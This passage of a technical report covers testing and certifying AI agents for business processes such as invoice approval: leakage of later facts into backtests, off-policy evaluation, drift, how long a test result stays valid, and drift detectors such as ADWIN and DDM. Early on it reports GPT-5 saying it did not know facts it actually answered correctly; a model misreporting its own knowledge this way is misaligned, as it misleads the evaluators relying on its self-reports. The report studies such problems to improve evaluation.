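Telling a model to ignore what happened after a certain date does not work either. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, tested models on dated facts such as inflation figures and share prices. When they told GPT-5 to answer as if it were an earlier date, the share of answers in which it claimed to already know the outcome fell from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy hardly changed. Asking the model what it knows is no better, since GPT-5 gave the right answer for 61% of the facts it said it didn't know, compared with about 27% expected from guessing.

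A model's release date is a safer boundary, as long as the vendor does not update the model under the same name. But using that date leaves few records for testing a new model. GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September 2026, so in early December a company has only three months of records that the model cannot have read about. Cases at the paint company often took more than two months, so many from that period would still be open.

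### How much pretraining inflates a score

Knowing an outcome does not always help a model with a task. When Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol for companies' actual earnings per share, it was roughly right for 87% of results published before its knowledge began to fade and 31% of those published after it had faded. But when models had to forecast earnings from older financial reports, their errors did not grow significantly more from the first period to the second than those of an older comparison model.

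*Look-Ahead-Bench* (Benhenda, 2026) suggests that trading agents do much better in periods that their training data could cover. An agent using DeepSeek 3.2 beat a buy-and-hold strategy by 20.7 percentage points in one such half-year and trailed it by 1.0 point in a later half-year. However, the test used only five stocks, and a simple trading rule with no memory lost 10.8 points between the same periods. *DatedGPT* (2026) makes a cleaner comparison, between models of the same family trained with and without later text. In one family, the later text raised the return of a simulated stock portfolio by about 17%, but another family showed no such gain.

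A common check for leakage compares a model's scores on questions settled before and after its training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that this check can mislead. They scored five leading models only on forecasting questions settled after the models' cutoffs, so the answers could not have been in the training data. Four of the five still did clearly better on the older questions, probably because they had more background information about them. This legitimate advantage looks just like leakage. Equal scores before and after the cutoff do not rule out leakage either, because without it the model might have done worse on the older questions.

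Zhang and Stadie instead look for a sudden jump at the cutoff, since legitimate knowledge should fade gradually. They measure forecasts by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 0 for perfect forecasts and 0.25 for always forecasting 50%. They compared GPT-5.5's forecasts with ones that related models had made before the outcomes existed, and found a jump of 0.078 at GPT-5.5's cutoff. A broader comparison found no significant jump for three other models, but it could easily have missed one smaller than 0.05.

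Even a vague memory can distort a backtest. Suppose a model without leakage would give a 60% chance to an event that later happens. Its squared error would be 0.4² = 0.16. If a half-remembered news story moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 80%, the squared error falls by three quarters, to 0.04.

Benchmarks that keep adding new tasks show the same problem. LiveCodeBench dates its programming problems by when they appeared in contests. Zhang and Stadie found that, relative to newer models, GPT-4o's success rate was 9.0 percentage points higher just before its cutoff than just after it, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's was 9.5 points higher. In tests of coding agents, *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) found that Kimi K3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 83.8% to 68.0% when the requirements or starting code of 89 familiar tasks changed slightly. The changes may have caused some of this drop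 by making the tasks harder. By contrast, *FIRE-Bench* (2026), which tests whether research agents can rediscover published findings, found no consistent advantage on older tasks of similar difficulty. It had only 40 tasks and wide margins of error, so this is weak evidence that the agents had no leaked knowledge.

A company's private log is less likely to be in a language model's training data than exam questions or share prices, because its invoices rarely appear on the web. The risk for private logs comes mostly from related news in the training data. The paint company's log, however, is a public research log that has been online since 2019, along with many analyses of it, so a current model's training data may already include descriptions of its unusual cases.

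### Search tools and memory

An agent that can search the web may find later information even if its model has none. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, used the date filters of Google and DuckDuckGo to search for pages from before each of 393 forecasting questions opened. The answers to these questions were already known, and at least one page gave away the answer for 41% of the questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo. One article from 2016 had a sidebar of related stories that included a missile launch in December 2023. On 93 questions with such a page, a model's Brier score improved from 0.24 when it received only clean pages to 0.11 when it received the pages with the strongest leaks.

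Even with every page containing later facts removed, search results can hint at later events, because search engines rank old pages by what people care about now. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a search for "October 7", restricted to dates before 2022, that prominently returned articles about conflict in the Middle East. A forecaster in 2021 would have had no reason to connect that date with the subject.

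Inside a company, the equivalent risks are a policy page staff have edited since the test period and notes the agent saved during a later pilot. *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (2026) recommends retrieving only from data as it stood at the time, with a clear record of its source. For an invoice agent, that means restoring old copies of the supplier file and policy pages, clearing the agent's memory, and turning off live web search.

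Shadow running avoids these problems more simply, because the agent records its proposal before anyone has decided the case, so neither the model nor its tools can contain the answer. The proposal must stay hidden from the clerk deciding the case, who might otherwise copy it. A simulation with invented suppliers and rules also prevents the agent from recalling real events. A staged rollout excludes later information too, but it exposes the company to errors that shadow running would have revealed at no risk.

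### What would have happened otherwise

A replay test compares an agent's choices with the steps recorded in past cases. Even if the agent has no leaked knowledge, the recorded step is only what someone did. One clerk might call the supplier about a price difference and another might email, and both could be right. The log also does not show what would have happened if a clerk had paid an invoice instead of holding it. Pal and Bhattacharya acknowledge that their replay of the purchasing log does not replace evaluating an agent in use.

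Off-policy evaluation is a set of methods for estimating how well a new way of deciding would have worked, using records of decisions made in another way. A policy here is a rule that gives the probability of each action a in each situation x. The simplest method gives each recorded decision a weight:

weight = π_new(a|x) / π_old(a|x)

It then multiplies each outcome by its weight and averages over all records. This gives more weight to choices that the new policy would make more often than the old one did.

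Suppose 1,000 similar invoices have a small price difference. Clerks paid 800 and held 200, and 720 of the paid invoices and 190 of the held ones turned out well. An agent would hold them all. The paid invoices get a weight of 0 and the held ones a weight of 1/0.2 = 5, so the agent's estimated success rate is 190 × 5 / 1,000 = 95%, compared with 91% for the clerks. The agent would score only 20% on a replay test, because it disagrees with the clerks on every invoice they paid.

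This estimate is correct only if nothing missing from the log affected both the clerks' choices and the outcome. If the clerks held invoices from suppliers they had heard complaints about, for example, those invoices are not a fair sample.

The method also needs overlap, meaning that in each situation people must sometimes have taken the action the agent would take. If clerks paid every invoice under $100, the log contains no evidence about what happens when one is held. Such gaps are common because business rules exist to make everyone act alike. Blind mass, the measure from the previous section, gives only a rough idea of the problem. It weights decisions by how often people made them, so it is a poor guide to an agent that would often choose differently.

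Overlap is much harder to achieve in longer cases, because the weights of all the decisions in a case multiply. Suppose an agent makes five decisions per case, and clerks would make each one the same way half the time. Only 1 case in 32 then matches the agent throughout, so a log of 1,000 cases contains about 31 useful ones, each with a weight of 32.

### Off-policy estimates when conditions change

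When conditions change, ordinary off-policy evaluation estimates how the agent would have done in the past, which is not what a certificate needs. No weight can fix this directly, since there are no records from the future to give weight to. Shimizu, Narita and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity*, partly get around the problem by using patterns that repeat. To estimate results for next December, their method uses the records from past Decembers and multiplies the usual weight by

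1 / (share of all records that come from December)

A separate prediction model is meant to account for other changes over time. If every month has the same number of invoices, the extra factor is 12. In the example above, each held December invoice would then count 60 times, and only about 17 of the 1,000 invoices would be held December invoices. The estimate becomes more relevant but much less precise.

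Shimizu and colleagues' estimates were more accurate than earlier methods in simulations with seasonal patterns. When the seasons carried little information, all the methods performed about equally. Past seasons offer no help with a new approval rule that has no counterpart in earlier years. *Asymptotically Unbiased Off-Policy Policy Evaluation when Reusing Old Data in Nonstationary Environments* (2023) covers an easier situation, in which the dates of past changes are known and a few records from the current period already exist. A company could be in this position a few weeks after changing a rule.

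Shadow running provides current cases and lets experts judge each disagreement on its merits, but it does not show the outcome of a proposal that nobody carried out. Simulators can calculate the outcome of every choice, but their results are only as good as their assumptions about the business. Yang and colleagues give the example of SimBank, a simulator for testing decisions in business processes. A staged rollout can supply real outcomes. If the company picks 5% of low-risk invoices at random for the agent and leaves the rest to clerks, it can compare the two groups directly, without guessing why a clerk held a particular invoice.

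### Surroundings that change during a task

At each step of a typical replay, the agent receives the situation as the log recorded it, so it never acts on a value that was correct when the agent read it but has since changed. In real work, a warehouse might correct a goods receipt while the agent is still checking the price.

Kadu, Gopal and colleagues (2026), in *EnvOS*, built a simulated workplace to test this. In one task, an agent used emails, a calendar and a booking website to arrange a clinic appointment. After the agent had seen where a session would take place, the software changed the location without announcing it. The page with the location stayed available, so the agent could have checked it again. The researchers gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 the same 16 tasks with three versions of the confirmation page:

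| What the confirmation page added | Successful bookings |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 of 16 |
| A reminder to check the location, with a link | 2 of 16 |
| The reminder, the link and the current location | 15 of 16 |

When given only a reminder, the agent followed the link in 1 of the 16 tasks. The difference between 2 and 15 is too large to plausibly be chance, but the difference between 0 and 2 could easily be. The current location may have helped because it visibly contradicted what the agent had seen, or because it saved the agent some of its 48 permitted actions. The experiment can't show which explanation, if either, is correct.

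The same model, Claude Opus 5, did much better at approving insurance claims. In this test, the software changed the maximum payment after the agent had read the policy. Without help, Claude Opus 5 reread the policy every time and approved the right amount in all 10 cases. Its instructions referred to the policy in force at the time of approval, which may have prompted it to check. Claude Sonnet 5, another Anthropic model, succeeded in 1 of 10 cases without help and 9 of 10 when the approval page showed the current policy, but this difference was not significant after correction for all the study's tests.

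These results support certifying a whole deployment instead of a model, since changing one page turned almost certain failure into almost certain success. The results do not show how often agents fail in real offices, because Kadu and colleagues made the change happen at a damaging moment in every task. They also ran each task only once per version of the page.

Simulation suits this problem because the tester can choose the moment of the change and knows the right answer. But the simulator needs testing too. Kadu and colleagues found 11 defects in their own system during development, and 7 of them had already affected software that scored a model. In a later check, an outside AI system made 39 deliberately corrupted records of test runs, and their software accepted 12 as clean, though Kadu and colleagues dispute some of the cases.

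Shadow running shows how often values change while an agent works. The company can record each value the agent used and check whether it was still correct when the agent would have acted. Shadow running does not test the effects of the agent's own actions on other systems, such as an invoice posted twice after a slow response. A staged rollout does, and the company can limit the damage by allowing only small, reversible payments.

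### When the agent changes the process

Performative drift occurs when a system's decisions change the process it works in. In the notation of the first section, P_future(X, Y) then depends on which agent the company deploys. A lenient invoice agent and a strict one would face different invoices after a year, even if they started with the same suppliers.

Camacho and Conover (2011), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, documented such a change in Colombia. The government used a formula to turn households' survey answers into a poverty score, and families below a threshold qualified for welfare programs. After local officials received the formula, unusually many households began scoring just below the threshold. Earlier surveys could not have shown how people would respond. The score came from a fixed formula, not an AI agent, but suppliers have a similar incentive to learn which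 overcharges an agent lets through.

Past data can even mislead us about how a new policy's performance will change over time. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (2023) gives the example of walking and running. If the data come mostly from running, the performance of walking may also decline over time, presumably because running causes wear. Predicting how well walking will perform requires an estimate of the decline that would occur under walking. Likewise, if strict clerks have kept suppliers honest for years, a log of their work would make a lenient agent look safer than it is.

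The agent also changes the records that the company will use for later tests. Suppose an agent decides whether to pay 1,000 invoices, wrongly pays 30 of them, and nobody notices. In a replay of these records, a second agent that repeats all 30 errors scores 100%, while one that corrects them scores 97%. The records also lose overlap, because an agent that always makes the same choice leaves no evidence about the alternatives. To limit both problems, the company can log who made each decision and keep sending a random sample of invoices to clerks who can't see what the agent would do.

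Shadow running reveals little about performative drift because people still make the decisions, so suppliers have nothing new to respond to. A simulation can include suppliers who raise their prices whenever an overcharge succeeds, but the tester has to assume how quickly they learn. Simulation is therefore more useful for finding out which reactions would be dangerous than for predicting which will occur.

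A staged rollout can measure how suppliers and staff really react to the agent if it lasts long enough and assigns the right units. If invoices were assigned at random, the same supplier would deal with both the agent and the clerks. The company should instead assign whole suppliers at random and compare how their overcharges change over several months. This comparison would still not show whether warehouse staff count less carefully, because they handle deliveries from both groups. To detect that, the company would have to introduce the agent at some warehouses before others.

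## How long a test result stays valid

Shadow running and staged rollouts give a company a steady supply of recent decisions that people have checked. To estimate the agent's current error rate, the company must choose how many weeks of these decisions to count. Counting more weeks reduces the effect of chance but includes decisions made under older conditions. Extending the same calculation forward gives a validity period, which is how long people may rely on a certificate if nothing else ends it first.

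### More data or newer data

Suppose an agent handles 200 cases a week, people check all of them, and the agent was wrong in about 10% over the last k weeks. If the errors are independent, the standard error (the typical gap between the measured and true rates due to chance) is

√(0.10 × 0.90 / 200k) = 2.12/√k percentage points

Suppose also that the true error rate may rise by 0.3 points a week. The cases in the window are on average (k − 1)/2 weeks older than the latest ones, so the measured rate may lag behind the current one by

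0.3 × (k − 1)/2 = 0.15(k − 1) percentage points

| Weeks counted | Standard error | Lag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.12 | 0 | 2.12 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 0.15 | 1.65 |
| 4 | 1.06 | 0.45 | 1.51 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 1.55 |
| 8 | 0.75 | 1.05 | 1.80 |
| 12 | 0.61 | 1.65 | 2.26 |

Four weeks is best, with a total of about 1.5 points, though three weeks is almost as good. In general, if one week of data has a standard error of s and the error rate drifts by d a week, the best window is about (s/d)^(2/3) weeks. If the error rate drifts eight times as fast, the best window is a quarter as long.

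### From a window to a validity period

If the company permits an error rate of 13%, the time left is

(permitted rate − measured rate − sampling margin − lag) / drift per week

With a four-week window, the current rate may be as high as 11.5%. If it rose from there by 0.3 points a week, it would reach 13% in about five weeks.

One standard error is a thin margin, because the true rate will be more than that far above the measured rate about 16% of the time by chance. A one-sided 95% margin is 1.645 standard errors. With that margin, the best window is five weeks, with a total of 2.16 points, and only about 2.8 weeks of validity remain.

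Checking more cases helps up to a point. With 400 cases a week, the 95% version would give 4.4 weeks. With an unlimited number it would give 10 weeks, because the error rate could still rise from 10% to 13% in that time. The company should choose the length of the window before it sees the results. If it picks whichever window gives the latest expiry date, it will tend to pick one whose results look good by chance.

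### Letting the data choose the window

Choosing the window this way requires a known limit on drift, which most early research on the problem assumed. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (Mazzetto and Upfal, 2023) removed that requirement. Its method starts with the latest record and keeps doubling the window until the data in the longer and shorter windows differ by more than chance would explain.

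Han, Huang and Wang (2024), in *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift*, applied a related idea to testing. Let r be the agent's true error rate in the latest week and r̂ₖ the measured rate over the last k weeks. With high probability,

|r̂ₖ − r| ≤ bias(k) + noise(k)

Here bias(k) is the largest difference between r and the true rate in any week of the window, and noise(k) is a margin for chance. Nobody knows either exactly, so the method estimates both:

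1. For each k, compute r̂ₖ and a chance margin Nₖ = sₖ√(2 ln(2/δ′)/nₖ) + 8 ln(2/δ′)/(3(nₖ − 1)). Here nₖ is the number of cases, sₖ is the standard deviation of their errors (counting each case as 0 or 1), and δ′ sets how cautious the margin is.
2. Compare each window with every shorter window i by computing |r̂ₖ − r̂ᵢ| − (Nₖ + Nᵢ). The estimated bias Bₖ is the largest of these values, or 0 if none is positive.
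3. Choose the window with the smallest Bₖ + Nₖ and report its error rate.

With t weeks of data and δ′ = δ/(3t), the chosen window k̂ satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|r̂ₖ̂ − r| ≤ C · minₖ [bias(k) + noise(k)]

where C grows only logarithmically with t and 1/δ. In words, the estimate is nearly as good as if someone who knew all the past changes had chosen the window. But the right-hand side contains the unknown bias, so the company can't read an error margin off this guarantee. The guarantee also covers only the present.

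An invented example shows what "nearly" can mean. An agent handles 200 cases a week. It got 5% of them wrong until a rule changed four weeks ago, and has gotten 20% wrong since. The table uses the settings from Han and colleagues' experiments, which drop the second term of Nₖ and set δ′ to 0.1.

| Weeks counted | Measured error rate | Chance margin | Estimated bias | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
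| 1 | 20% | 6.9 | 0 | 6.9 |
| 4 | 20% | 3.5 | 0 | 3.5 |
| 6 | 15% | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 12.5% | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 12 | 10% | 1.5 | 5.0 | 6.5 |

The method selects a six-week window and gives a rate of 15%, which is 5 percentage points too low. It does not detect this bias because the six-week and four-week rates differ by less than their combined margins of error. With 2,000 cases a week, it would select the correct four-week window. A tester who knows when the rule changed should start the window at that point.

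In their experiments, Han and colleagues used the method to choose between models, not to estimate one model's error rate. In one experiment, which covered 200 weeks, the models estimated what share of machine learning preprints were about deep learning. In another, which covered 192 months, they predicted apartment prices in Dubai. Lower numbers are better in both columns.

| Periods counted | Preprints (excess squared error, in thousandths) | Apartments (squared error) |
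|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.7 | 0.071 |
| 4 | 4.5 | 0.069 |
| 16 | 2.4 | 0.071 |
| 64 | 1.7 | 0.091 |
| 256 | 1.9 | 0.095 |
| Adaptive | 2.4 | 0.071 |

The best fixed window was 64 weeks for the preprints but 4 months for the apartments. The adaptive method was not the best on either dataset, and a fixed window of 16 weeks or months matched it exactly on both. The advantage of the adaptive method is that it doesn't require choosing a window length in advance.

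*Adaptive Estimation and Learning under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Baby, Tang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the window with wavelets, which describe a series as a sum of short-lived patterns and can follow a trend instead of averaging over it. On the same apartment data, the simplest version had a lower error than Han and colleagues' method when only 1% of the data was available for comparing models (0.072 against 0.079), but a slightly higher error with 5% (0.074 against 0.072). It may therefore suit companies that can check only a few cases. *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference under Unknown Temporal Drift* (2024) extends the adaptive window from averages to quantiles. A company could use it to estimate, for example, the loss that only 1 error in 20 exceeds.

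### Errors that cluster or come to light late

The standard error above is too small if errors come in groups, for example when an agent misreads every invoice in a supplier's new format. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) reports that on Elec2, a stream of electricity market records, the variance of a running error estimate was 9 times what independent errors would give. Some of the excess may be real drift, which the calculation did not separate out. If the same factor applied to the invoice agent, its standard errors would triple. The best possible total with a 95% margin would then be about 4.7 points, more than the 3 points available, so the company could not certify the agent at all.

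Errors discovered late cause a different problem. A duplicate payment may go unnoticed until the supplier sends a statement, and until then the case counts as correct. *Drift or Immaturity?* (Yin, Amoaba et al., 2026) proves that common adaptive window methods then get worse with more data. Suppose the true error rate is always 10%, but people have found only 40% of the errors from the latest week, 70% of those from the week before, and all of the older ones. The measured rates are 4%, 7% and 10%. With enough cases, the method detects the difference, keeps only the latest week and reports 4%.

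Yin and colleagues correct for errors that come to light late by dividing the number found so far by the number that would have been found if every case had been an error. Over four weeks, people have found 62 errors. If every case had been an error, they would have found 200 × (0.4 + 0.7 + 1 + 1) = 620, so the estimated rate is 62/620, the correct 10%. In tests, this correction cut the error in predicted rates by 73% for small-business loans and 91% for federal court cases. The company has to learn from older cases how quickly errors come to light, and if that pace has changed, more data will not remove the resulting error in the estimate.

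### Where the drift rate comes from

The adaptive window avoids assuming a drift rate when estimating today's error rate. A validity period still needs one, because it concerns weeks that haven't happened yet, and the result is very sensitive to it. With a 95% margin and the best window for each rate, the invoice agent's certificate lasts as follows:

| Assumed rise per week | Best window | Validity left |
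|---|---|---|
| 0.15 points | 8 weeks | 8.3 weeks |
| 0.3 points | 5 weeks | 2.8 weeks |
| 0.6 points | 3 weeks | 0.6 weeks |

The company could estimate the rate by fitting a line to its weekly results. With 12 weeks of 200 cases each, the slope would have a standard error of about 0.18 points a week. A measured rise of 0.3 points a week would be compatible with anything from a slight fall to a rise of 0.65, so the certificate might last half a week or need no expiry date. With 26 weeks of results, the standard error would fall to 0.06, but only if the drift was steady for that half year.

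The best evidence from a deployed agent is from Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*. They analyzed 2,611 reviewed job interviews that a voice-and-video agent conducted between March and August 2026. They estimated that after about five weeks (95% interval 1 to 21) without new reviews, uncertainty about the agent's reliability would equal the largest change they saw around a software release. Most of the change over the period came in a few steps, including one in late May that no release explained. When they excluded that step and the releases, the estimated drift in their overall score was zero.

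The agent was mostly improving, but its raw scores barely rose because a stricter reviewer had joined in May. The raw trend was 0.002 standard deviations a month, compared with 0.102 after adjusting for reviewer. A company that changes its reviewers could just as easily miss a decline.

The assumed pattern of drift matters as much as its rate. Zhang and Esposito assume that reliability moves up or down at random, so uncertainty grows with the square root of time. If the invoice agent's error rate typically moved 0.3 points a week at random, instead of rising steadily by that amount, the five-week window and 95% margin would give about 26 weeks of validity instead of 2.8. The chance of exceeding 13% at some point before then would still be higher than 5%. A company would need a good reason to assume random movement, since clerks' shortcuts and outdated instructions mostly increase errors.

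Another approach is to measure directly how long an old model lasted. *From Network Experience to Subscriber Retention* (2026) did this for a model that predicts which customers will leave a mobile operator. The model met its targets for up to five months, and measures of change in the input data did not explain the later drop in performance. The study covers one model at one company, so other models might last for a shorter or longer time.

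Drug makers make a similar calculation to set a shelf life. The shelf life ends when a one-sided 95% confidence bound on the average measurement crosses the permitted limit, according to a summary by PQRI (2016), a research institute for drug quality. The FDA guidance *Q1E Evaluation of Stability Data* (2004) warns that any extension beyond the period tested assumes that the same pattern of change will continue, which the existing data can't confirm. For drugs stored at room temperature, even favorable results justify a shelf life of at most twice the period tested, and no more than 12 months beyond it. The guidance also recommends checking the extension against new data as soon as they exist. A similar but probably stricter cap would be sensible for agents, because the chemistry of a drug's decay usually stays the same, whereas a manager can change an approval rule overnight.

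### Changes that have not happened yet

No holdout can put an upper bound on the size of a sudden change that has not yet happened. Suppose a new rule raises the agent's error rate from 10% to 20% next Monday. The assumed drift would take 33 weeks to cause the same increase. The test records would look the same whether or not the rule was coming.

The model vendor can cause such a change too. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, tested language models that decided how much to invest in startups whose founders differed only in name and university. Vendors had retired two of the four models tested in September 2025 by the following September, and a third was no longer available through the same service. The fourth, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, still ran under the same dated name, but its preference for founders from elite universities had shrunk by about a fifth. The prompts were identical,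 and Facchini could not determine what had changed. The vendors' notice periods for changes ranged from zero to six months, while New York City lets employers rely on a bias audit of a hiring tool for up to a year.

Even a test that restarts regularly can exceed its error limit when disruptions are short. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) evaluated a method for comparing an updated model with the old one. The method restarts every 2,000 cases and is meant to be wrong in at most 5% of these windows. In simulations, it was wrong in 0.01% of windows under smooth drift but 6.5% under sudden bursts, some of which were shorter than the window. Collecting 2,000 cases from the invoice agent would take ten weeks.

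A certificate can deal with sudden changes by listing events that end it early, such as a new approval rule or a model update. Zhang and Esposito's unexplained step in late May suggests that such a list will miss some changes, so the company also needs to check its records and the agent's errors for signs of them. The next two sections cover these checks.

### Stating the assumption

A certificate with only a score might state that the agent was wrong in 10% of 1,000 cases in the five weeks to 30 October. The score describes only that period, so anyone who relies on it in December is assuming that the error rate has not drifted. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) argues that AI governance documents generally have this defect. It proposes that each state which events end its validity, how long it stays valid otherwise, and who must start the review. The certificate that Hsu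 and colleagues propose would state the first two.

A certificate with a drift assumption would also state, with 95% confidence, that the error rate should stay below 13% until 18 November if it rises by at most 0.3 points a week and no listed event occurs. Later results can show that this assumption was wrong, and a reader who expects faster drift can recalculate the date. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) builds a drift assumption into the score itself, multiplying a certified agent's robustness by e^(−λt), where t is the time since certification and λ is the rate of decay. The paper justifies this formula by describing the decay as slow at first and faster later, but exponential decay is fastest at the start.

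A precise expiry date can make a guess look like a measurement, so the certificate should list the measured 10% separately from the assumed 0.3 points, with the evidence for each. A reader who thinks 0.6 points is more realistic can then see that the certificate is valid for only about three days.

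## Detecting change in a process

A company can search its event log for changes that a certificate's list of events misses, without anyone having to judge whether the decisions were right. Programs called drift detectors compare recent cases with earlier ones and raise an alarm when the difference is larger than chance would explain.

### Two windows of cases

*Detecting Sudden and Gradual Drifts in Business Processes from Execution Traces* (Maaradji, Dumas and colleagues, 2017) presents a method that later studies often use for comparison. It takes finished cases in time order and compares the latest w cases (the detection window) with the w cases before them (the reference window).

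For each window, the method counts how many cases follow each pattern of steps. Two cases have the same pattern if they contain the same steps in the same order, ignoring the order of parallel steps. The method treats two steps as parallel if each directly follows the other somewhere in the log. For example, if clerks sometimes check the price just before the bank details and sometimes just after, both orders count as one pattern. Ignoring this order prevents some alarms about harmless reordering, and Maaradji and colleagues found that accuracy was consistently lower without it.

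A chi-square test then compares the two sets of counts:

χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

O is the number of cases with a given pattern in one window, and E is the number expected if both windows had the same mix of patterns. Because the windows are the same size, E is the average of the pattern's two counts. The sum covers every pattern in both windows. A p-value below 0.05 means that chance alone would produce a difference this large less than 5% of the time.

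Suppose a fifth of a company's invoices are for services, and the company starts to require a signed confirmation for them. With w = 100, the reference window has 80 invoices for goods, 20 for services without a confirmation, and none with one. If the mix of invoices stays the same, the detection window changes as follows:

| Cases finished since the change | Goods | Services, no confirmation | Services, confirmation | χ² | p-value |
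|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80 | 18 | 2 | 2.1 | 0.35 |
| 20 | 80 | 16 | 4 | 4.4 | 0.11 |
| 30 | 80 | 14 | 6 | 7.1 | 0.03 |

In the last row, the expected counts are 80, 17 and 3. Each window contributes 0 + 9/17 + 9/3 = 3.53, so χ² is 7.06, above the limit of 5.99 for three patterns. (The p-values are rough, since the test is unreliable when many expected counts are below 5.)

The method repeats the test after every finished case, so the p-value will sometimes fall below 0.05 by chance. To reduce false alarms, it raises an alarm only after w/3 significant results in a row, here about 33. In the example, the alarm would come after about 62 cases. These 33 results are weaker evidence than 33 independent results would be, because consecutive tests share nearly all their cases.

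At 200 finished cases a week, 62 cases accumulate in about two days. But the method can use a case only after it has finished. Cases at the paint company often take more than two months, so if a new rule applied only to new orders, the detector would need months to find it.

### Window size and gradual drift

A small window contains too few cases for the test, while a large one can include two changes that the test detects as one. On artificial logs, the F1 score was about 0.45 with windows of 25 cases and leveled off with windows of around 150. Maaradji and colleagues considered 100 cases the best compromise between accuracy and delay.

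The method also resizes the window each time it moves forward, multiplying the window's size by the number of distinct patterns in the new position divided by the number in the old one. If the number of patterns rises from 20 to 22, a window of 100 cases grows to 110. With a starting window of 25 cases, this raised the F1 score to 0.85 and cut the average delay from 110 cases to 28.

To find gradual drift, the method looks at each pair of consecutive alarms. If the company is phasing in a new version of the process, the cases between the two alarms should be a mixture of the old version and the new one. The method therefore looks for weights x and y such that

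H_between ≈ x · H_before + y · H_after

where each H is the set of pattern counts for one period. A second chi-square test checks the fit. Suppose the share of services with a confirmation is 0% before the first alarm, 10% between the alarms and 20% after the second, while the share without one falls from 20% to 10% to 0%. An equal mixture fits perfectly, so the method reports one gradual drift. If most of the cases in between followed a pattern absent from both other periods, no mixture would fit, and it would report two sudden drifts. A weakness of this approach is that the method accepts a mixture whenever the test can't reject it, which is more likely when the period in between has few cases.

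### Other ways to compare behavior

Another approach compares new cases with a process model, a diagram of the permitted sequences of steps. In *A Conformance Checking-based Approach for Drift Detection in Business Processes*, Gallego-Fontenla, Vidal and Lama (2019) build such a model from the first 100 cases, then track its fitness and precision. Fitness is the share of recent cases that the model can reproduce. Precision, in their simplified version, is the share of the model's direct links between steps that still occur in recent cases.

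The method needs both fitness and precision to detect changes in either direction. If clerks who used to do two checks in either order now always do the price check first, the model can still reproduce every case, so fitness stays the same, but precision falls because one of the model's links no longer occurs. If the change goes the other way, fitness falls instead. The method flags a window when either measure shows a statistically significant trend, and it reports a drift once the number of consecutive flagged windows equals the number of cases in a window.

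Lu and colleagues, whose method found the new approval route for travel claims, start from single events. When one step directly follows another for the first time in the current window, they treat that moment as a possible drift. They then compare how often each pair of consecutive steps occurs before and after it, and check that the new pair contributes to the difference. Some other detectors also work on events and can use unfinished cases, which avoids the wait at the paint company. But Lu and colleagues' backward search for vanished steps is better suited to reviewing a log than to detecting drift early.

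*Time-aware Concept Drift Detection Using the Earth Mover's Distance* (Brockhoff, Uysal and van der Aalst) measures drift as the work needed to turn the earlier mix of cases into the later one. The measure can also include the timing of steps, which most detectors ignore.

*Determining Window Sizes using Species Estimation for Accurate Process Mining over Streams* addresses how many events a window needs. Its method estimates the total number of kinds of step, including unseen ones, as

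S + f₁² / (2f₂)

where S is the number of kinds seen, f₁ the number seen once and f₂ the number seen twice. The sequence that illustrated the Good-Turing estimate has five kinds of step, two seen once and two seen twice. This gives 5 + 4/4 = 6, so one kind is probably still missing. The method closes a window when the steps seen so far seem to account for enough of the process's behavior. During a simulated gradual drift to a more complex process, the average window grew from 9.3 events to 11.3, and then to 13.3 afterwards. A growing window may be a sign of change, but the method raises no alarms and the paper does not test it as a detector.

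### ADWIN and DDM

Researchers outside process mining have developed detectors for any series of numbers. One of the best known is ADWIN (adaptive windowing), which Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà published in 2007. It keeps a window of recent values between 0 and 1, such as whether each case included a price change. It considers every way of dividing this window into an older part with n₀ values and a newer part with n₁. If the averages of the two parts, μ₀ and μ₁, differ enough, it reports a change and drops older values. The rule is

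|μ₀ − μ₁| ≥ √( ln(4/δ′) / (2m) )

where 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁, δ′ = δ/(n₀ + n₁), and δ sets how many false alarms the user accepts.

Suppose 20% of 400 older cases had a price change, and the share then jumps to 40%. With δ = 0.05 and 100 newer cases, ADWIN needs a difference of 26 percentage points between the averages to detect a change, so it does not detect this 20-point jump. The threshold falls below 20 points only after a little over 200 newer cases.

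DDM (drift detection method), which João Gama and colleagues introduced in 2004, tracks a model's error rate. After i predictions, let pᵢ be the share that were wrong and sᵢ = √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/i) its standard error. DDM remembers the values p_min and s_min from the moment when pᵢ + sᵢ was lowest. It then applies two limits:

- warning: pᵢ + sᵢ ≥ p_min + 2 · s_min
- drift: pᵢ + sᵢ ≥ p_min + 3 · s_min

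A company can apply DDM to the error rate of a simple model that predicts the next recorded step, rather than to the agent's error rate, since the log contains the answers. Suppose this model has been wrong in 20% of 1,000 predictions, and a change in the process raises its error rate to 40%. DDM gives a warning after about 70 more predictions and reports a drift after about 150. DDM becomes slower the longer a process has been stable, because pᵢ averages over all predictions since the last reset. If the model had made 10,000 predictions before the change, DDM would take about 420 more to report the drift.

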